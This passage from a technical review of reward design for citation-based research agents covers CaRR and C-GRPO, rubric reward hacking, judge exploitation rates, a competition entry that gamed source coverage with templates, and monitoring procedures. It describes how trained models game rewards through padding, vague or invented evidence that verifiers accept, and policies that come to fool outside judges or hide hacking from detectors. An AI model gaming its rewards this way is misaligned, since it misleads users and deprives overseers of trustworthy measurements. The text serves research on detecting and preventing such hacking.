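The number of claims or references in these formulas depends on what the agent writes. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) instead divides by a number fixed before the agent starts. Its citation-aware rubric reward, CaRR, is for questions that take several linked facts to answer.

Take the question "In which city was the director of the film that won the Palme d'Or in 1994 born?" (The actual training questions are deliberately more obscure.) A language model splits it into three required facts with blanks for the unknown names:

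1. [Film] won the Palme d'Or in 1994.
2. [Director] directed [film].
3. [Director] was born in [city].

After the agent answers, a judge checks whether the final response names the film, the director and the city, and discards any fact that still has a blank. The judge then checks whether the pages cited in the response support each remaining fact, using only text that the agent saw while searching. Finally, a program starts from the answer and follows the supported facts from one name to the next. The reward is the number of facts it reaches divided by the number of required facts.

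Suppose the cited pages support facts 1 and 3 but not fact 2. The program starts from the city and reaches fact 3 and the director. Without fact 2, nothing connects the director to the film, so fact 1 earns no credit and the reward is 1/3 rather than 2/3. This stops the agent from earning credit for true but unrelated facts.

CaRR measures how much of the question an answer covers, so deleting a required fact always lowers coverage. If it measured coverage of the model's own list instead, an agent could raise coverage by deleting items it doesn't use. Repeating a fact earns nothing because each fact counts once. Vague wording fails if it leaves out a name, and an invented fact fails unless a cited page happens to support it. In theory, CaRR is the strongest design of the group against the four outcomes.

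The reward has two gaps. First, the judge pools the text of all cited pages, so a fact can pass even if the page cited beside it is the wrong one, and extra pages don't lower the reward. Zhang and colleagues count at most 20 cited addresses to prevent the agent from raising its reward by citing large numbers of pages, but that limit is generous for a question with three facts. Second, the reward covers only the required facts, so false statements the agent adds to its explanation don't lower it.

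Their training method, C-GRPO, gives credit for evidence only when the final answer is correct. The reward is 0 for a wrong answer and 0.7 + 0.3e for a correct one, where e is the completion's CaRR score divided by the highest in its group. Because e is relative, a correct answer with one supported fact out of three earns the full reward of 1 if no other completion in the group has a higher CaRR score.

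### Less room for shortcuts

A reward based only on correct answers gives the same score to an agent that checks every condition in the question and one that checks a single condition and guesses correctly. Zhang and colleagues call the second approach a shortcut. They compared C-GRPO with ordinary GRPO, which rewards only correct answers, and E-GRPO, which also gives partial credit for wrong answers when the agent finds the right names. All three used the same starting models and training questions.

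The next table shows average accuracy over the four benchmarks, calculated from their results. They trained the agents with a limit of 64,000 tokens per attempt and tested them with limits of 64,000 and 128,000.

| Training | 4B model, 64k → 128k | 30B model, 64k → 128k |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers only | 22.8% → 30.3% | 29.3% → 37.6% |
| Followed by GRPO | 27.8% → 28.7% | 35.6% → 37.0% |
| Followed by E-GRPO | 28.5% → 30.5% | 33.7% → 38.4% |
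| Followed by C-GRPO | 32.8% → 36.6% | 38.2% → 43.0% |

With 128,000 tokens, the GRPO models did slightly worse than the models they started from. They gained little from the extra tokens, as one would expect if they had learned to stop after taking a shortcut. C-GRPO faced the same limit in training, so the limit alone can't explain the difference between the two methods. Zhang and colleagues conclude that C-GRPO discourages shortcuts and leads to more thorough checking.

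Accuracy is only indirect evidence of this. The comparison with GRPO isolates the effect of the evidence reward as a whole, but not the effect of each of the three steps. The comparison with E-GRPO is harder to interpret because that method differs in two ways, by ignoring citations and by rewarding wrong answers.

### Mechanisms with and without a comparison run

An improvement after training doesn't show that every term in the reward helped. The next table separates mechanisms that researchers varied while keeping most other things the same from those they only included in a design. The scores are benchmark averages and are not comparable between systems.

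| Mechanism | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu's citation reward, steps 650 to 1,300 | With and without it | 60.6 with, 61.2 without |
| DR Tulu's criteria added during training | With and without them | Up to 2 points lower without |
| DeepRubric's criteria written from evidence | Criteria from the question alone, or from a search on it | 67.1, against 64.8 and 63.3 |
| CaRR as a whole | C-GRPO and GRPO | 2.6 to 8.0 points higher with CaRR |
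| DeepRubric's count target, minimum length and spread score | None | Unknown |
| InternReviewer's citation limits and penalties | None in the main text | Unknown |

Researchers have good evidence for some ways of deciding what a report should contain, but they haven't isolated the effect of rules that directly govern the number of citations. On the scientific benchmark, DeepRubric's citation precision was 91.5 percent and its recall 72.2 percent, close to DR Tulu's without the extra terms. The two systems differ in too many other ways to show whether those terms help. In a blinded comparison of 30 pairs of reports, human raters preferred DeepRubric's citations in 11 pairs and DR Tulu's in seven, with 12 ties, so any difference is probably modest.

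### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

All the rubric-based designs assume that an answer improves as it satisfies more criteria. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found two ways this assumption can fail. The judge may credit criteria the answer doesn't satisfy, or the answer may satisfy the criteria and still get worse.

The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on medical and scientific questions that came with rubrics. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in one pair of runs, and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B was the judge in the other. Three frontier models from different companies, none of them used in training, then graded the answers against the same rubrics.

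Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected. They call this share the exploitation rate.

| Measure | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
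| Exploitation rate, medical | 39% → 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | 63% → 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Testing the judge before training would have given little warning. On the untrained model's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited only 10.3 percent of all criteria. But once the model satisfies the easy criteria, judge errors can account for a growing share of the reward it can still gain. In larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the medical exploitation rate also started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points.

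Some of this rise may be noise, because a borderline criterion can change from unmet to met by chance between two checkpoints, and such changes make up a larger share of new credit as real progress slows. But results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, suggest that the weak judge did real harm. The model trained with it peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge reached 0.316 and was still improving.

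The judges' mistakes resemble two of the outcomes for evidence. In 32.9 percent of 53,447 wrongly credited cases, the criterion required two things and the answer gave one. In about 3 percent more, the criterion required a list and the answer gave too few items. In 21.1 percent, the answer only matched the topic, which is how vague evidence passes a check. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of errors was nearly the same, so a better judge reduces these errors without eliminating any particular kind.

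The second way is more troubling for research agents, because a better judge didn't prevent it. Even after training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, strong judges preferred the trained model's answers when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers when they had no rubric. The gains were mostly in completeness and in criteria that require something to be present. Factual correctness, relevance, conciseness and overall quality declined.

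All the criteria in these rubrics had positive weights. This encourages padding, as does giving a point for every pass with no penalty for failures. Mahmoud and colleagues found that as scores on presence criteria rose, answers got longer and contained more claims, and the judges without a rubric rated them lower. They call this evidence correlational because they didn't train a model on rubrics that penalized errors or irrelevant material.

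### How far this applies to agents that cite sources

The model in that study neither searched nor cited, and a claim-by-claim citation reward should discourage unsupported padding. But it wouldn't stop an agent from adding claims that are true, well sourced and irrelevant. DeepRubric looks more exposed to this than DR Tulu. Its criteria all have weights between 0 and 1, and its checking step removes negative criteria, whereas DR Tulu adds negative criteria during training.

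One of the scientific benchmark's scores, answer precision, measures relevance. During reinforcement learning, it rose from 91.0 to 98.8 for DR Tulu and barely changed for DeepRubric, from 94.2 to 94.0. Neither agent shows the decline that Mahmoud and colleagues found. DR Tulu's gain is consistent with the idea that negative criteria help, but DR Tulu also started lower and trained for much longer.

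Shao and colleagues also tried a much weaker judge, Qwen3-8B, the model they had built the agent from. When it both wrote the criteria and judged the answers, the agent's average score rose from 53.9 before reinforcement learning to 58.3 after 1,000 steps, compared with 59.6 using their usual GPT-4.1 models. So a weak judge doesn't always ruin training. But these benchmarks mostly grade reports with their own rubrics, and in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, the judges that missed the decline were the ones with rubrics. Zhu and colleagues asked people which reports they preferred overall, but they compared DeepRubric with DR Tulu rather than with an agent before reinforcement learning.

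Later work proposes changes to the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the model can't keep optimizing against the same list. This should make a particular criterion harder to exploit, but dropout can't penalize a fault that no criterion covers. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubric before training, when a developer can still add a criterion for false or irrelevant claims.

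## Warning signs during training

A model's evidence can get worse while its training score rises. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows this in a small simulation where the verifier accepts some wrong answers. As training went on, the verifier accepted more answers, but the share that were correct eventually fell. The verdicts alone could not reveal the decline, because the same verdicts were consistent with several different trends in correctness. Developers therefore need measurements from outside the reward, and they need several because each one can look normal while some part of the evidence gets worse.

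### Four bad lists with perfect ratios

Suppose an untrained model lists eight distinct items. Its reasoning cites seven of them and five pass the verifier, so coverage is 88 percent and the pass rate is 63 percent. After training, the model might do any of the following:

- List three sound items.
- List two sound items four times each.
- List eight items too vague to fail.
- List eight invented items that the verifier wrongly passes.

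If the reasoning cites every item, coverage and the pass rate are 100 percent in all four cases. Counting the items catches only the shortened list. Counting distinct supported items also catches the repetition, because the count falls from five to two, but the count rises to eight for the vague and invented lists. To catch those two, someone has to read the items and check whether they are true.

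| Measurement | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Items the reasoning never uses | Short, repetitive, vague or invented lists |
| Source coverage | Supplied sources the answer ignores | Citations that don't support their claims |
| Citation precision | Unsupported citations | Lost findings, repeats, vague claims |
| Items listed | Shrinking or padding | Worse items in a list of the same length |
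| Distinct supported items | Shrinking, repetition, lost findings | Vague items, and false ones that pass |
| Duplicates | Repetition | Paraphrases, if the program compares only wording |
| Reasoning length | Reasoning reduced to a stub | Long reasoning that only restates the list |
| Unparseable answers | Broken or cut-off output | Any fault in a readable answer |
| Abstentions | Refusals to answer | Forced answers with invented support |
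| Explicit identifiers, such as DOIs | Growing vagueness | Invented identifiers |
| Spot checks of truth | False items and invented sources | Rare faults, omissions, irrelevant facts |

Zhang and Stadie had a warning in their first run because they logged coverage, which fell sharply. In a later run, coverage could have stayed at 100 percent even as the lists shrank. Shin and Kim saw precision double in a run that eventually lost supported findings.

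Ratios and counts can also rank two finished models differently. Shin and Kim trained a version of their clinical model without the local memory of individual events. In this version, 43.1 percent of bullets were unsupported, compared with 44.0 percent in the full model. But it cited fewer distinct supported findings per answer, 4.00 compared with 4.15, and the gap was wider under strict matching, at 2.41 compared with 2.73.

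The log should count unparseable answers and abstentions separately, because they distort the other averages. Scoring an unparseable answer as zero coverage makes it look like an answer that cites nothing, and leaving it out hides the failure. In Sahoo and Shenk's legal experiment, citations per answer rose tenfold while readable answers became rare. The log should also record which answers reached the token limit, since a cut-off answer can look like a refusal.

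A drop in explicit identifiers is an easy-to-check sign that citations are becoming vague. Goyal's model stopped giving most of its DOIs, while more of its references passed the check. But a model can invent a DOI as easily as a title, so a steady number of identifiers doesn't rule out invented references.

### When nearly every source gets a citation

Source coverage has a ceiling, and a simple program can reach it. Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *UTS at CheckThat! 2026*, describe their entry in a competition to write fact-checking articles from supplied web pages. The overall score is the average of source coverage, citation precision, citation recall and similarity to an article written by a human. These are the top five of the 11 teams:

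| Team | Source coverage | Citation precision | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 56.3% | 67.1% | 0.546 |
| UTS | 99.6% | 29.9% | 0.484 |
| DS GT CheckThat | 90.2% | 24.0% | 0.428 |
| Facty | 99.5% | 23.1% | 0.427 |
| UCPH RMT | 99.3% | 14.4% | 0.419 |

Three teams cited more than 99 percent of the sources, but their precision ranged from only 14 to 30 percent. The winner cited little more than half of the sources. Source coverage still distinguished most of the top teams from the six below them, none of which exceeded 57 percent, but it no longer indicated which of the top teams was better.

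The UTS program reached 99.6 percent by filling in a template. It copied a sentence from each supplied page and added a citation, without checking whether the page was relevant. Galat and Rizoiu suspect that the winner instead left out citations that the judge would reject, but they haven't tested this.

The precision figures also need caution. UTS copied its sentences from the pages it cited, so a good judge should have accepted nearly all of them. The actual judge was Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, and even before the team added any framing, it accepted only about a third. The winner's lead may therefore owe something to writing in a style that this judge accepts. (The "recall" in this competition is the share of citing sentences that the judge accepts. With one source per sentence, it equals precision, so the overall score counts the same verdicts twice.)

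### Reasoning that varies but ignores the question

A model can write differently each time and still pay little attention to what the user asked. In *RAGEN-2*, from April 2026, Wang and colleagues studied this input-agnostic reasoning in agents that act over several turns. Wang and colleagues also presented the work at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. They use two quantities, where X is the question and Z is the reasoning:

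- Entropy within a question, H(Z|X), measures how unpredictable the reasoning is once the question is known.
- Mutual information, I(X;Z), measures how much the reasoning reveals about which question it answers.

They add up to the total variety of the reasoning across all questions, H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X).

Suppose there are two equally common questions, one about a basketball player's pay and one about a court case. A healthy policy has two equally likely ways of reasoning about the pay and two different, equally likely ways of reasoning about the case. Given the question, there are two possible texts, so the entropy is 1 bit. Across both questions there are four, so the total entropy is 2 bits. The difference is the mutual information between the question and the reasoning, and this 1 bit is enough to identify the question from the reasoning.

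Suppose the policy has four stock paragraphs about weighing the evidence carefully, and is equally likely to use any of them for either question. Entropy within a question rises to 2 bits, total entropy is still 2 bits, and mutual information is zero. A developer who watched only entropy would see the reasoning become more varied.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for long texts, so Wang and colleagues estimate mutual information with a matching test. They compute the probability the model assigns to a piece of reasoning after each question in the batch. The match is correct if the probability is highest after the question the reasoning was written for. With 64 questions, reasoning that ignores the question would match correctly about 1.6 percent of the time.

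### How well mutual information tracked success

Wang and colleagues mostly trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, on tasks such as mathematics and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Without their remedy, the matching score fell before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high. The share of correctly formatted answers was not a useful warning sign, because it could be near 100 percent in runs with low mutual information.

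Across runs with different training settings, the best measure of mutual information had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success. The correlations for entropy were between −0.11 and −0.14, so higher entropy went with slightly lower success, if anything. Mutual information was the better monitor, but it accounts for only about 15 percent of the variation in success ranks.

They attribute the problem to low reward variance. If all the completions for a question earn nearly the same reward, the differences in reward give little information about what to improve. The KL penalty and entropy bonus still act on every completion, whatever the question. When they sorted questions by reward variance, the part of the update that came from rewards grew with the variance, while the part from the penalty and bonus stayed flat.

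The argument needs adjusting for GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards and so magnifies small differences between them, along with any noise in those differences. Wang and colleagues derive a lower bound on this noise that is inversely proportional to the reward variance.

A more direct test used four Sokoban runs, each trained on a different quarter of the questions, sorted by reward variance. Success was 21.1 and 19.5 percent in the two runs with higher variance, and 10.7 and 11.0 percent in the two with lower variance. Mutual information also fell from the highest quarter to the lowest. This is good evidence that reward variance matters, but weaker evidence that input-agnostic reasoning caused the poor results, since a model also learns little from questions on which every attempt earns the same reward.

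### Training only on questions with varied rewards

The paper's remedy is to rank the questions in each batch by reward variance, keep the highest-ranked ones until they account for 90 percent of the total variance, and skip the rest. With PPO, an older relative of GRPO, this raised peak success by an average of 6.9 percentage points over four tasks. With GRPO, the paper reports an average gain of 3.7 points, but its four individual results average only 2.4, and one of them is a loss of 3 points.

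The gain from filtering also varies between what appear to be repeats of the same Sokoban experiment. Success was higher with filtering in all three comparisons, rising from 13 to 29 percent, 16 to 24 percent and 17 to 38 percent, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Some results also show how mutual information can be misleading. These Sokoban runs differ in which questions they kept, and the matching score comes from the step when success peaked.

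| Questions kept | Peak success | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17% | 54% |
| Highest reward variance, up to 90% of the total | 38% | 84% |
| Variance at least a fifth of the batch's highest | 45% | 36% |
| Selected by reasoning length | 16% | 91% |

The matching score was worst in the most successful run and best in the least successful one. A low score therefore justifies reading some of the model's reasoning, but isn't enough to reject the model.

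### Applying the test to evidence lists

Wang and colleagues studied reasoning text, so applying their test to evidence lists is an extrapolation. A developer could score each list in the same way, placing it after every question in the batch. This should catch a policy that gives every athlete the same items about experience and market conditions.

Checking whether each evidence list can be matched to its question would probably miss template collapse. When a question is about a particular player, three items about that player are easy to match to it, even if every list has exactly three items. Invented figures would match just as well as real ones. The player's name alone might be enough for a match, so the developer should replace names with placeholders first. Nobody appears to have tested this version of the check.

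### A judge outside the reward

A second judge can reveal when the training judge's scores have become too generous. *Rubric Dropout* reports an experiment in which two judges graded the same medical answers every 20 training steps. One supplied the reward, and the other was a stronger model from a different company. Both judges' scores rose until around step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent and began to decline. The training judge's score kept rising to 72 percent, and the gap grew from 29 to 44 points.

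One judge's score rose while the other's fell, which was the warning sign. A large gap alone could mean that one judge always gives higher scores, but a constant bias can't explain opposite trends. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much per token, which is affordable for occasional checks but not for every completion.

The outside judge's errors can also change as the policy changes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifiers, describes a policy trained against judges that reason before giving a verdict. The policy's answers came to fool the outside judge as well. The review also cites another study in which an auditing agent that could not see the judge flagged all six hacked runs. A developer would need to know how often such an agent flags runs that weren't hacked.

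Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no judge. They put the grading rubric in the model's prompt, sample ten answers per question, and measure how much less probable those answers become when they remove the rubric. The drop is small if the model already writes as though it had the rubric. Across four training runs, this measure correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the scores from a panel of outside judges. It also peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, whereas the training judge's score kept rising until the end of training or close to it.

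But this measure can't reveal a fault that the rubric leaves out. It kept improving in the runs with the stronger training judge, even though judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model's answers. Instructions about evidence could replace the rubric in this test, but the test would still miss any fault the instructions leave out.

### A monitoring procedure

No study has tested a complete set of monitors for citation-based rewards. The following procedure combines the parts that have some support:

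1. Audit the reward before training, as Liu and colleagues did by editing logged answers to see which faults still scored well.
2. Run the untrained model on a fixed set of questions and save the full distribution of every measurement. An average isn't enough. Lists of 4, 7, 9 and 12 items have the same average length as four lists of 8, but only the latter suggest a template.
3. During training, log the counts behind every ratio: items listed, cited, supported, distinct and repeated. Count unparseable answers, cut-off answers and abstentions separately.
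4. Keep the measuring program fixed, or rerun it on old answers after any change. When the CheckThat! organizers corrected their citation parser, UTS's precision fell from 38.9 to 29.9 percent with no change to its articles.
5. Compare lists across questions. Look at the spread in their lengths, the items that recur, and perhaps the matching score from *RAGEN-2*.
6. At regular intervals, check a random sample of items with a verifier outside the reward, and have a person check some of its verdicts. Include items that passed.

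Rechecking citations that passed matters because the outside verifier makes mistakes too. Naboulsi points out that researchers can't plant fake citations as a test the way they can plant a loophole in a coding task. Detecting fake citations therefore takes an audit, which has its own error rate.

A developer needs a sample of about 200 items from before the change and 200 from after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in false items from 10 to 20 percent. The sample must be larger if false items tend to occur in the same answers.

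Good results early in training don't make later checks unnecessary. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied reward hacking in models that write code. It found that the initial rate of hacking was not enough to predict when hacking would become dominant, and that the timing varied substantially even between repeated runs.

### When a monitor becomes a target

If a developer responds to falling coverage by adding coverage to the reward, coverage may recover, but it is no longer independent evidence that the list is good. The reward then favors anything that raises coverage, including deleting uncited items. Deng and colleagues warn of a similar problem with interventions during training, which give models an incentive to hide hacking from the detector.

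The UTS team's system shows the effect without any training. For each supplied page, the program chose a sentence and used the competition's own judge to check whether the page supported it. If the judge rejected the sentence, the program tried another from the same page. On 3,372 validation articles, this raised citation precision by about three points but hardly changed similarity to the human-written articles. Both the rejected sentences and their replacements came from the cited pages, so the program was mostly finding sentences the judge would accept.

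A monitor can also become a training target when it is kept out of the reward but used in another loss. Shin and Kim left their bullets-only test out of the reward, but the sufficiency loss trained the model on the same test. The test result would therefore be expected to improve even if the bullets became no more informative.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, by Wang and colleagues, extends the warning to monitors that developers use to decide when to stop training. The pressure is weaker there because developers use the monitor only to choose among saved checkpoints, not to shape individual answers. This still favors checkpoints that happen to score well on the monitor. Developers should therefore keep at least one check, preferably one that tests whether claims are true, out of both the reward and the choice of checkpoint.

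### False alarms

A shorter list is sometimes an improvement. Shin and Kim's final model wrote shorter lists because it dropped unsupported bullets, and an alarm based on length alone would have flagged it. Similarly, an alarm based on source coverage would have flagged the winner of the CheckThat! competition.

Shorter reasoning is equally ambiguous. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues describe it as a sign that reasoning no longer depends on the input, but reasoning also got shorter in a Sokoban run with their filter, which generally kept the mutual information between input and reasoning high. Entropy can fall because the model has become more confident about a task it now does well. Abstentions should rise if a model has learned to admit that it lacks evidence.

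A developer can interpret a shorter list by comparing it with the one the model gave for the same question before this training. The shortening is a problem if the missing items were sound and useful, even if precision has risen, but not if they were unsupported, repeated or irrelevant.

Some alarms will also occur by chance. A developer who tracks the 11 measurements in the table at 15 checkpoints makes 165 comparisons. With a 5 percent false-alarm rate for each, there would be about eight false alarms even if nothing had changed. Waiting for the same signal at two checkpoints in a row would remove most of these, but it would also delay real warnings.
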